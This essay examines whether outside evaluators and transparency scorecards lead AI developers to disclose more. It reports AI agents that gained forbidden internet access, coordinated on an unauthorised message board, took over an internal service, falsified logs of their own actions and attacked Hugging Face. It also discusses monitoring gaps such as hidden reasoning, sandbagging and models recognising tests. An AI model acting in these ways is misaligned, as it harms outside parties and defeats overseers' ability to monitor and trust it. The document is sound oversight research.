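METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks and estimated that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 40 minutes. Assuming another six months of rapid progress, METR projected that OpenAI's models might reach 13 hours 25 minutes on the same measure. It judged that even models capable of 20-hour tasks would probably be unable to automate most AI research or survive on their own outside a developer's control, so it concluded that the risk was low.

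This conclusion would be wrong if the test had greatly underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI might have trained the model in a way that hid them, or withheld a technique that made the model much more capable. METR could not rule out either possibility by running more tests, so it asked OpenAI.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told it |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the test results misleading | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
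| The model was not suddenly much better at deceiving testers | Its capabilities matched the growth in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think that its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any method known to improve performance drastically |
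| The model could not easily sabotage OpenAI's safety work | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, or give it access to security-critical functions without some human oversight |
| METR's forecast rested on reasonable assumptions | Confidential |

A developer that wants a favourable conclusion has a reason to answer the evaluator's questions. If it refuses, the evaluator has to weaken the conclusion or tell readers that the developer would not confirm an assumption. Readers of an ordinary system card may never notice that a fact is missing, but they can see from a published checklist what the evaluator asked. They also know that the developer could answer many of the questions, since it must know, for example, what work it gives its own model.

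This pressure depends on the evaluator being free to report a refusal. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, so they could have objected to any mention of a refusal. METR's GPT-5 report went through a similar review, which METR says did not change its conclusions.

The last row of the table is an example of a partial answer. Readers know that OpenAI gave METR information about the assumptions behind METR's forecast, and that METR still published the forecast. They can infer that the information was probably not alarming, but they can't use it to make their own forecast.

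METR did not verify OpenAI's statements and assumed that they were true. How much such a statement is worth depends on how likely a developer would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that training made the results misleading, and that a developer without this problem would always give the assurance. If a developer with the problem would also give it half the time, whether through dishonesty or ignorance, the reader's estimate after seeing the assurance should be

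0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%

If a developer with the problem would give the assurance nine times out of ten, the assurance lowers the estimate only to about 9%. If an evaluator instead ran a check that catches the problem nine times out of ten and found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 1%.

The wording of the assurances matters for the same reason. OpenAI could truthfully say it knew of no contradictory evidence even if it had never looked for any. Its statement that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work is more useful because it describes OpenAI's own conduct and an employee could contradict it.

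METR did run some checks of its own. It read the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model was deliberately performing badly, although it described its evidence as weak. It also tried the model with OpenAI's own coding software to see whether this improved the results, but the model seemed to do worse. These checks give OpenAI's assurances some support, but they can't reveal a training method whose effects didn't show in the model's answers.

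OpenAI might have published some of these facts without being asked. In the gpt-oss model card, it volunteered that it had put no direct training pressure on the models' reasoning. The checklist is more likely to have prompted the statements about OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because developers seldom describe such use in that much detail. The checklist was a request for facts and did not require OpenAI to do anything differently.

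### Anthropic corrects an answer

Anthropic's answers to a similar checklist show how an assurance can be mistaken and how an evaluator can discover the mistake. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging human efforts, for example by undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes two months of exchanges between METR and Anthropic before both documents came out.

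Anthropic first gave METR an unredacted draft, a critical review by one of its own teams, samples from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 did not cross a threshold for autonomy. METR then sent the checklist and asked Anthropic to let its employees see the company's answers. It also asked to interview staff who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee when it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's.

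METR published the full list of questions but not the answers, which Anthropic had given in confidence. It followed up on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring
- a deceptive persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- the growth in effective compute between models, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods
- training that might have affected how openly the model reasoned
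- whether any employee had raised a formal concern about the report or the documents it relied on.

The fourth question led to the most important correction. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning without giving them up. Anthropic had relied partly on Opus 4's written reasoning to argue that the model was safe. In the checklist, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

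In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic later explained how it had dealt with such pressure on that model, Opus 4 and another newer model. METR also reported in its review that Opus 4 and 4.1 had been under this pressure to a limited extent, although the answers themselves stayed confidential.

This is probably the best evidence of the four cases that a reviewer's question led a developer to publish something unfavourable. Before METR asked, Anthropic believed it had nothing significant to report. It might have found the problem while preparing its next system card, but the order of events suggests that the review at least led Anthropic to find it sooner. The case also shows that a false assurance need not be a lie, since Anthropic corrected its own answer once it had looked more carefully.

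The review also seems to have influenced Anthropic's plans. METR had recommended that the company avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and reported that Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction for future models. METR did not verify any change.

Anthropic also changed many of its arguments. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone. Most readers would never have seen the weaker arguments in the draft, so the public benefited from these revisions mainly by getting a better report.

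Three significant disagreements remained. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, but METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad goal might not require complex reasoning. METR also thought the model might recognise that it was being tested without saying so, which would make its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests less reassuring. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

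Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which covered training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between generations of models and internal research. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted material on capability growth from earlier models. The final report included the fact that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, but omitted the estimate itself. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

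METR could therefore vouch for an estimate that the public never saw. This is more helpful than OpenAI's reply about its internal thresholds, because METR had at least seen Anthropic's estimate and could tell readers that removing it was justified.

In 2026, METR was able to publish more of what Anthropic told it in private, such as the unanswered question in the staff survey behind the February risk report. Anthropic had chosen to include the survey in its report without that detail, so readers would probably not have learned it if METR hadn't asked. METR's main objections in the pilot concerned what a model might conceal, but in 2026 it questioned whether a small staff survey could support Anthropic's conclusion about automated research.

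### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

The investigation into the attack on Hugging Face differed from the other reviews because the public already knew that something had gone wrong. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents were responsible. On 29 July, it agreed to let METR and Redwood investigate the agents' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) announced on its website the same day that METR and Redwood were working on an assessment, so it could not then have cancelled the work without anyone noticing.

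The agreement covered seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had recently proposed for such investigations. These included which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that such investigations examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions, along with the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

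OpenAI initially planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices. METR says this grew to three visits as the investigators reported gaps in the data.

| Visit | Main data available | What the investigators concluded about it |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 records of individual agents, and all entries from the message board the agents had used, which arrived late on the last day | They could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the data were |
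| 5–6 August | The same records, with explanations of how OpenAI had selected them | The records covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 records, most of them new | The records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board |

Between the first two visits, the investigators asked for a broader set of data but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its limitations clearly. OpenAI accepted the offer because assembling the broader set would have taken much longer.

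During the second visit, the investigators found a way to measure the gap in the records. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the records for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent. They noted this limitation in their draft. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the records covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back to examine a much fuller set of records.

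METR says OpenAI arranged the last visit to address the limitations in the draft. Describing the gap seems to have got METR data that its original request had not, though OpenAI may simply have needed more time to collect the records. Either way, the report would have been much less useful to OpenAI as evidence of openness if it had been published with a statement that the investigators had seen less than a third of the activity.

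The extra records changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of the records of their own actions. They found this in over 7% of the records, always on a small scale. A report based on the first set of data would have left it out.

The investigators also could not question the internal model responsible for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

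The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR warned that these agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and might have misled the investigators without being caught. METR was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones.

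OpenAI had broad redaction rights but had agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation in general. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

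METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future incidents had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions. The admission is a good reason not to treat the investigation as fully independent, even though METR took no payment. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and could decide whether to invite METR again.

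METR had not seen OpenAI's technical report before the two organisations published their reports together on 26 August, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the agreed scope. The reports therefore complemented more than confirmed each other.

METR's report gave the public much more information about what the agents had done and why. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were involved. METR's report also quoted the agents' reasoning at length. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's report for including almost none of that reasoning, and nothing about how the company's employees had reasoned.

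But the facts most embarrassing to OpenAI's management came from OpenAI itself, because they fell outside METR's scope. OpenAI disclosed that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents communicating with one another and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in a cybersecurity test, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of an internal service. It made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and a few days later the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

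OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused mainly on them. From METR's report alone, the public would have learned a lot about the agents but very little about OpenAI's failure to stop them.

OpenAI would probably have published an account of the attack without METR. It disclosed its role before it reached an agreement with the investigators, and it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also faced pressure from officials. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the reports came out. A subpoena can force a company to give information to the authorities, but OpenAI chose to publish a detailed report.

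METR's presence may have affected how much OpenAI said, and when. In early August, OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference that described agents using unauthorised message boards since May. One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that their investigation began a week before the talk. So OpenAI knew when it spoke that outsiders were examining the incident, which in theory gives a developer a reason to publish first. But the talk also covered events that METR had no permission to investigate, so fear of METR's findings can't easily explain everything OpenAI disclosed.

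The detailed findings about the agents' reasoning and cooperation seem less likely to have been published without the investigation. OpenAI had all the records, but in its own report it used them mainly to reconstruct the security breach, and it said that METR and Redwood's work had informed its analysis. OpenAI also announced a long list of changes to its security, monitoring, training and incident response. METR was not allowed to assess these plans, so its report is not good evidence that the investigation led to them.

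### What came out without a reviewer

Hugging Face made the attack itself public without help from METR or OpenAI. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, informed Hugging Face and announced its role the next day. An attacked company can investigate its own systems and publish its findings without the developer's permission. A developer that then stays silent risks someone else tracing the attack to it.

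OpenAI faced no such pressure over the earlier incidents inside the company. In early July it discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, and on 6 July it told the software's maker about the vulnerability. This was responsible, since the maker could fix the flaw for other customers, but OpenAI did not tell the public what the agents had done. The detailed public accounts came in August, after the attack had drawn attention to OpenAI and the company had searched its records.

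That search also went beyond what METR could examine, because METR's agreement did not allow it to assess whether the agents had attacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that the agents had used credentials belonging to users of services other than Hugging Face and had attacked one of those services too. A developer's own search can therefore reveal more than an outside review with a narrow scope, if the developer has a strong enough reason to look and to publish what it finds.

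## Do public scorecards make developers publish more?

Scorecards can cover developers that would never let an investigator inside the company. An outside body rates several companies on what they have published, usually gives each a chance to add information, and then publishes the ratings. This requires less of a developer than a review by an investigator inside the company, but the raters see only what the developer chooses to show them.

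A scorecard works only if it leads a company to publish a fact it would otherwise have kept private. Rising scores don't prove this happened, because they can also rise when raters find information they had missed, when secretive companies drop out, or when companies publish the same facts because customers or governments want them. The most convincing evidence is a fact that first appears in a company's answer to the scorecard. Comparing rated companies with similar unrated ones would also help.

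### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index treats silence

A team based mainly at Stanford University published editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Foundation models are large models that companies can adapt to many uses. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team scores each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power, as well as the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, and its use after release, so only a minority concern test results.

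Two researchers score every answer separately and discuss any disagreements. Each company then sees its scores and can contest them or disclose more.

A company gets no point for an indicator it says nothing about, even if it considers the fact too obvious to state. Many readers don't treat silence as bad news, though in theory they should, and the scorecard partly corrects for this by withholding the point. A company gets the point for publishing a result even if the result is bad, so the scorecard gives it no reason to publish only flattering ones.

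But readers can't tell from a zero whether the company has the information. According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies that cited legal risk or trade secrets generally had what the team asked for, while others had never collected it and would have found it costly to produce. Both cases get the same score, though they call for different responses. Readers can sometimes tell them apart from the published reports, but not from the ranking alone. In 2025, for example, Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 indicators, which suggests that it had most of it.

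The 2025 edition added an exception that let a company earn a point by stating that it lacked some information and naming the outside party that had it, such as a cloud provider that knew how much energy a training run had used.

The team also changed how it collected information and which companies it scored.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The index team | The companies | Seven of the companies, and the index team for the other six |
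| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted from old ones, 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

### What companies added in 2024

The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that the index led companies to publish more, because the team recorded which information was new. On average, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. Some of it was too thin to earn a point, but the rest added 14.2 points to the average score, roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise.

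Changes in which companies took part explain little of the rest of the rise. The eight companies scored in both years gained 19 points on average, nearly as much as the overall rise. Five of them submitted newer models, which may have come with better documentation.

The team had probably also missed some public information in 2023. When it later compared its own searches with those of an AI agent, the agent found more relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team found more on an average of eight. In 2024 the team asked companies to supply the information, so it missed less. That change would have raised scores even if the companies had published nothing new.

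AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had no model card for its Jurassic-2 model when the index first scored it in October 2023, but released one while taking part in the next edition. Because the model was the same, a new product launch can't explain the timing. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days.

Customers may also have pushed companies to publish more. Some companies told the team that they took part because customers had asked about their products' transparency, and some said they already told customers more than they told the public. If so, the index gave companies a reason to publish facts they were already sharing privately, but it didn't create the demand for them. Bommasani and colleagues claim only that the index probably contributes to transparency alongside other pressures.

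Frontier developers disclosed much less new information than some smaller companies. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, whereas Anthropic gained 15, Google seven, Meta six and OpenAI one. In its only new disclosure, OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-generated content because the tool was inaccurate.

Some of the new information was also easy to give. Companies added the most about the people who produce training data, mainly because several clarified that they didn't use outside labour for this. The average score on that subject rose from 17% to 50%, but it was only 36% among companies that had not ruled out using such labour.

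### Why scores fell in 2025

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but the changes were more mixed among the nine companies rated in both years.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
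| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |

The average for these nine fell only from about 55 to 49, so most of the overall decline came from the change in which companies the team scored. For example, it added xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14, and no longer scored StarCoder's developers, who had the top score in 2024 with 85.

Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote them in both years, the average score fell only from 56 to 54. The questions had also become harder. A company could previously earn a point for describing several capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. The team also required code and prompts before counting a test as reproducible.

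The scores don't establish a general decline in openness. Large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset the drops at the other five companies that wrote reports in both years. The four frontier developers in the table did worse as a group, averaging 44.5 in 2023, about 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025.

Stricter questions can't explain all of that fall, because some developers gave less information about their newer models. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of computing power for GPT-4, but named no supplier for its later model o3. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues connect such changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Crowding out is a less likely explanation, since the index team had not published the missing facts itself.

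Another Stanford publication gives the same general impression. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that frontier labs are disclosing less.

Companies did not always keep up the disclosures they made for the index. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed for the first time the carbon emissions from training its model. A year later, it gave no figure for its new model and referred instead to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes.

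### What the index revealed about safety tests

The index has been less successful at drawing out safety results. In 2024, 12 of the 14 companies described their models' risks and eight demonstrated them with examples. Only five had published tests for unintentional harms such as bias, and only four had published tests for deliberate misuse. Of the eight companies scored in both 2023 and 2024, only AI21 Labs improved its score on safeguards.

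In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave 4 of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) a point for testing their models for risks before release and reporting the results at release. The other nine do not necessarily have secret results, because they may not have run the tests or may have published the results late.

By comparison, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and no company gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat those tests. This fits developers' commercial incentives. The index does little to offset those incentives, because it gives one point for publishing risk tests, the same as for capability tests.

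The 2025 index led some companies to disclose how they protected their model weights from theft, according to Wan and colleagues. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the US government had published nothing about these protections. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described them. The two groups differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The companies had to describe only their security measures, not how those measures had performed in tests.

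Companies can change their answers after seeing their provisional scores. In 2025, they clarified, corrected or added to an average of about 19 answers each, and scores then rose by an average of 9.7 points. A few of the score changes came from the team making its scoring more consistent, and many of the companies' edits may have clarified information that was already public. The 9.7-point rise therefore probably overstates how much new information companies released.

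### Comparing named companies with others

An earlier series of audits tested whether publicly naming companies changes what they do. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published tests of face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, all of which performed much better for some demographic groups than for others. About a year after the first tests, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' systems for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added systems from Amazon and Kairos.

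Bommasani and colleagues reported that the three named companies had considerably reduced their performance gaps. The gaps at Amazon and Kairos were about as large as the other three companies' gaps had been in the first audit. If better technology across the industry fully explained the improvement, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too.

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison of the named companies alone, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. With only two companies, it is hard to tell whether they had improved from an even worse starting point or differed from the others in skill or priorities.

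The named companies also changed their products, which is different from publishing private results. The auditors could test the systems themselves, so they didn't need the companies to reveal anything. A transparency index can't check an unpublished test this way, so a company can ignore the question and lose only a point.

Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison with the 2024 index. The six companies that were not in the first edition averaged 57.5, about one point less than the eight returning companies, so there was no sign that having been scored before gave companies a large advantage.

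The scorecards could still have had an effect. All 14 companies took part in the 2024 exercise, which could have raised the newcomers' scores to match those of the returning companies. Three of the six newcomers also released their models' weights openly, compared with three of the eight returning companies, and developers that do so tend to score higher. The newcomers could also have read the first edition, and because nobody scored them in 2023, how much they have improved since then is unknown.

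Researchers can also ask companies why they changed. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2022) of Ranking Digital Rights, an index of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen examined the index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Wan and colleagues report that some companies developed internal procedures for preparing their 2024 reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. These procedures suggest that the index affected those companies, but they don't show how much the companies would have published without it.

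SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety policies, also expects public ratings to influence developers through their reputations, particularly if a poor rating makes it harder to hire staff or deal with regulators. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that some companies weakened their commitments when revising these policies, without clearly explaining why. Public attention evidently didn't prevent this, though without it the companies might have weakened their commitments further.

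### Writing answers to win points

A company that wants a better score will probably start with the points that are easiest to earn. The 2024 results on risk are consistent with this, since far more companies described risks than tested for them. A company can describe a risk without running a test or revealing a bad result.

Vague answers could also earn points in the earlier editions. Wan and colleagues give the example of a company saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model. So they made several questions more specific in 2025. That should produce more useful answers, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time.

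In 2025, the team gave companies a sample answer for each indicator. IBM scored 95, and almost all its answers followed the format of the samples. This is fairly strong evidence that it wrote them for the index. The answers still have some value, because some contain information that developers rarely publish. For example, IBM estimated that one of its models had cost $10 million in total, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run.

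IBM also included its safety scores in its report instead of referring readers to another document. This is convenient, but readers would learn nothing new if the scores were already in the model's technical report. An index that counts answers gives IBM the same credit whether or not the scores were already published, unless it records which information is new, as the 2024 edition did.

Kuehnert and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI FactSheets. Vendors must submit one to join the coalition of public bodies that runs the scheme, or to sell to its members. The coalition mainly checks whether FactSheets are complete, not whether they are accurate or technically good, so a vendor can meet the requirement with an answer that reads like an advertisement.

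The frontier developers don't seem to be trying very hard to score well. They could gain several points by matching disclosures that IBM already makes, though IBM may have less to lose because disclosures about its models reveal fewer secrets that competitors want.

### The AI Safety Index and its survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers' safety practices as well as their openness. The summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index covered nine companies and 37 indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that seven experts graded the companies using public documents and survey answers available by 3 June. The final grades are averages of the experts' judgements.

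Five of the nine companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, which leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

| Edition | Companies graded | Companies that completed the survey |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 5 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 5 |

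In the July 2025 edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute (2025) counted survey participation as a separate indicator and linked to the answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The companies wrote these answers specifically for the scorecard. Fortune (2025) reports that five of eight companies answered the survey for the December edition.

Of the seven companies in the July 2025 edition, three answered the survey then and five answered it a year later. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had started answering, and xAI had stopped. This suggests that some companies have become more willing to answer, perhaps because they didn't want to look less cooperative than their rivals. It doesn't establish that they published more test results, because a company can complete a survey by restating its existing policies, and a letter grade doesn't show which answers were new.

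The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave one company a B+ for information sharing, two a B- and the other six between D+ and D-. Five companies had answered the survey, so at least two got a D+ or worse even though they had answered. The companies with better grades may already have been more open.

This index may also give companies less reason to reveal a bad result than the transparency index does. Publishing a bad result could raise a company's grade for information sharing but lower its grade for risk assessment. A developer that expects to lose more than it gains would do better to withhold the result, unless the reviewers assume the worst about missing information. The reviewers seem to penalise missing information to some extent. In a December 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute (2025) attributed the gap between the leading companies and the others partly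 to limited disclosure.

### Companies that decline to take part

The number of companies that wrote reports for the transparency index fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, even though the team contacted 23 companies instead of 19. The team scored six of the others from public information and left out the remaining ten. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, one said its staff were too busy, and one argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company focused on business customers. The results weaken that last argument, because the three highest scorers all focused on business customers.

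If companies can leave the ranking by declining to take part, those that expect a poor score have a reason to decline. Cohere and Inflection, for example, had scores in 2023 but declined in 2024 and disappeared from the table. The team publishes the names of companies that refuse, but few people who look only at the ranking will see them, so declining is similar to leaving an assessment silently.

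In 2025, the team reduced this problem by scoring six companies without their help. Those companies averaged 25, while the seven that wrote reports averaged 54. Companies willing to write a report are probably more open to begin with, so the index may not have drawn out all of the extra information. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on inherently public material, such as terms of use. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, compared with 3.5 for the others. They were more open, but the gap was much smaller in relative terms than on the full index, which suggests that writing a report also raised their scores.

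Scoring a company without its cooperation doesn't necessarily persuade it to cooperate next time. Mistral wrote no report for the 2025 transparency index, scored 18, and then came last in the 2026 AI Safety Index. In NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the Future of Life Institute's president says the organisation contacted Mistral many times but got no answer to its survey. In response to the ranking, Mistral said the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models. That might be a fair objection to some of the questions, since Mistral develops open models, but a company can publish its safety test results whether or not it releases its weights.

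## What happened when outside reports were tried in other fields?

It is hard to tell how much effect the reviews and scorecards had, because there are only about a dozen AI developers to compare. Medicine has thousands of clinical trials and environmental ratings cover hundreds of companies, so researchers in those fields can compare organisations that an outsider contacted or rated with others that it did not. Cybersecurity provides a single well-documented case, in which Microsoft privately admitted that one of its public statements was wrong and then took months to correct it.

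### Clinical trials with missing results

Medical researchers have long left the results of many trials unpublished, so doctors have to choose treatments using only part of the evidence. A 2007 US law requires the organisation in charge of certain trials (the sponsor) to post results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome.

Sponsors also have to register their trials, so anyone can see which results are missing. Registration removes most of the doubt about whether a result exists. The same kind of doubt helps AI developers stay silent without looking suspicious.

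The law requires sponsors to post trial results, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine them more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. But DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found no record of a fine or any other enforcement action. They estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019. Because sponsors faced no penalty for staying silent, posting results was close to voluntary in practice.

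The researchers identified 4,209 trials whose results were due.

| What the sponsor had done by 16 September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Posted results on time | 1,722 | 41% |
| Posted results late | 964 | 23% |
| Posted nothing | 1,523 | 36% |

If readers had treated missing results as a bad sign and acted on it, far more sponsors would have posted results. But a missing entry in the register doesn't always mean that a sponsor is hiding something. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted summary results in the register for 46% of them but published journal articles about 69%.

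Disorganisation seems to explain some of the failure to post trial results. After allowing for other differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of posting results on time were about three times those of universities and similar sponsors. The sponsors with the most registered trials had odds about 12 times those of the sponsors with the fewest. US government bodies did worst, posting 31% of their results on time. The researchers suggest that experience and good internal procedures help sponsors report on time.

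Frontier developers are more like large drug companies than small university departments, so disorganisation is a weaker excuse for them. Overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, which suggests that some companies had decided not to post their results.

### Naming every late sponsor

DeVito and colleagues also run a public website, updated daily, that lists each overdue trial and names its sponsor. They described the site in a 2018 paper. The share of trials with results posted on time did not improve between July 2018 and September 2019. The website had no large, obvious effect in that period, but there was no comparison group, so the share might have been lower without it.

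A similar website seems to have had more success in Europe, where European Commission rules also require sponsors to post results within a year. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) examined 7,274 trials and found that 49.5% complied. They also ranked the trials' sponsors and built a tool to keep the figures current.

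*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*, a later study of trial reporting, says that the European website was accompanied by an advocacy campaign, which eventually led policymakers and others to demand change from research institutions. The institutions then improved rapidly. Nobody can separate the website's effect from the campaign's. The website probably gave campaigners and officials specific failures to point to, and their demands probably did more to move the institutions than the website did alone.

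An unenforced law may also have some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at trials that were almost all outside the US law. The universities had reported only 1.6% of them in line with the World Health Organization's recommended practice, whereas sponsors covered by the law posted 41% of theirs on time. This comparison probably exaggerates the law's effect, because British universities have little reason to use an American register and may have published their results elsewhere.

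### Asking about one missing result

The evidence for private reminders is better than the evidence for public lists because researchers have tested reminders in randomised experiments. In 2014, Maruani and colleagues randomly selected 190 of 379 completed trials with missing results and emailed the people responsible for them. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication, these were Phase IV trials, which study treatments already approved for sale, and the emails were personal reminders of the US law. The researchers wrote the emails as a survey and mentioned the legal duty and possible penalties only indirectly.

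*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* reports that six months later, the register had results for 24% of the trials whose researchers got an email and 14% of the others. The emails therefore led to results for about 19 trials that would otherwise still have had none. With groups of this size, sampling error alone means the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points. The study's main measure was also set at three months, not six, which makes the six-month figure somewhat weaker evidence.

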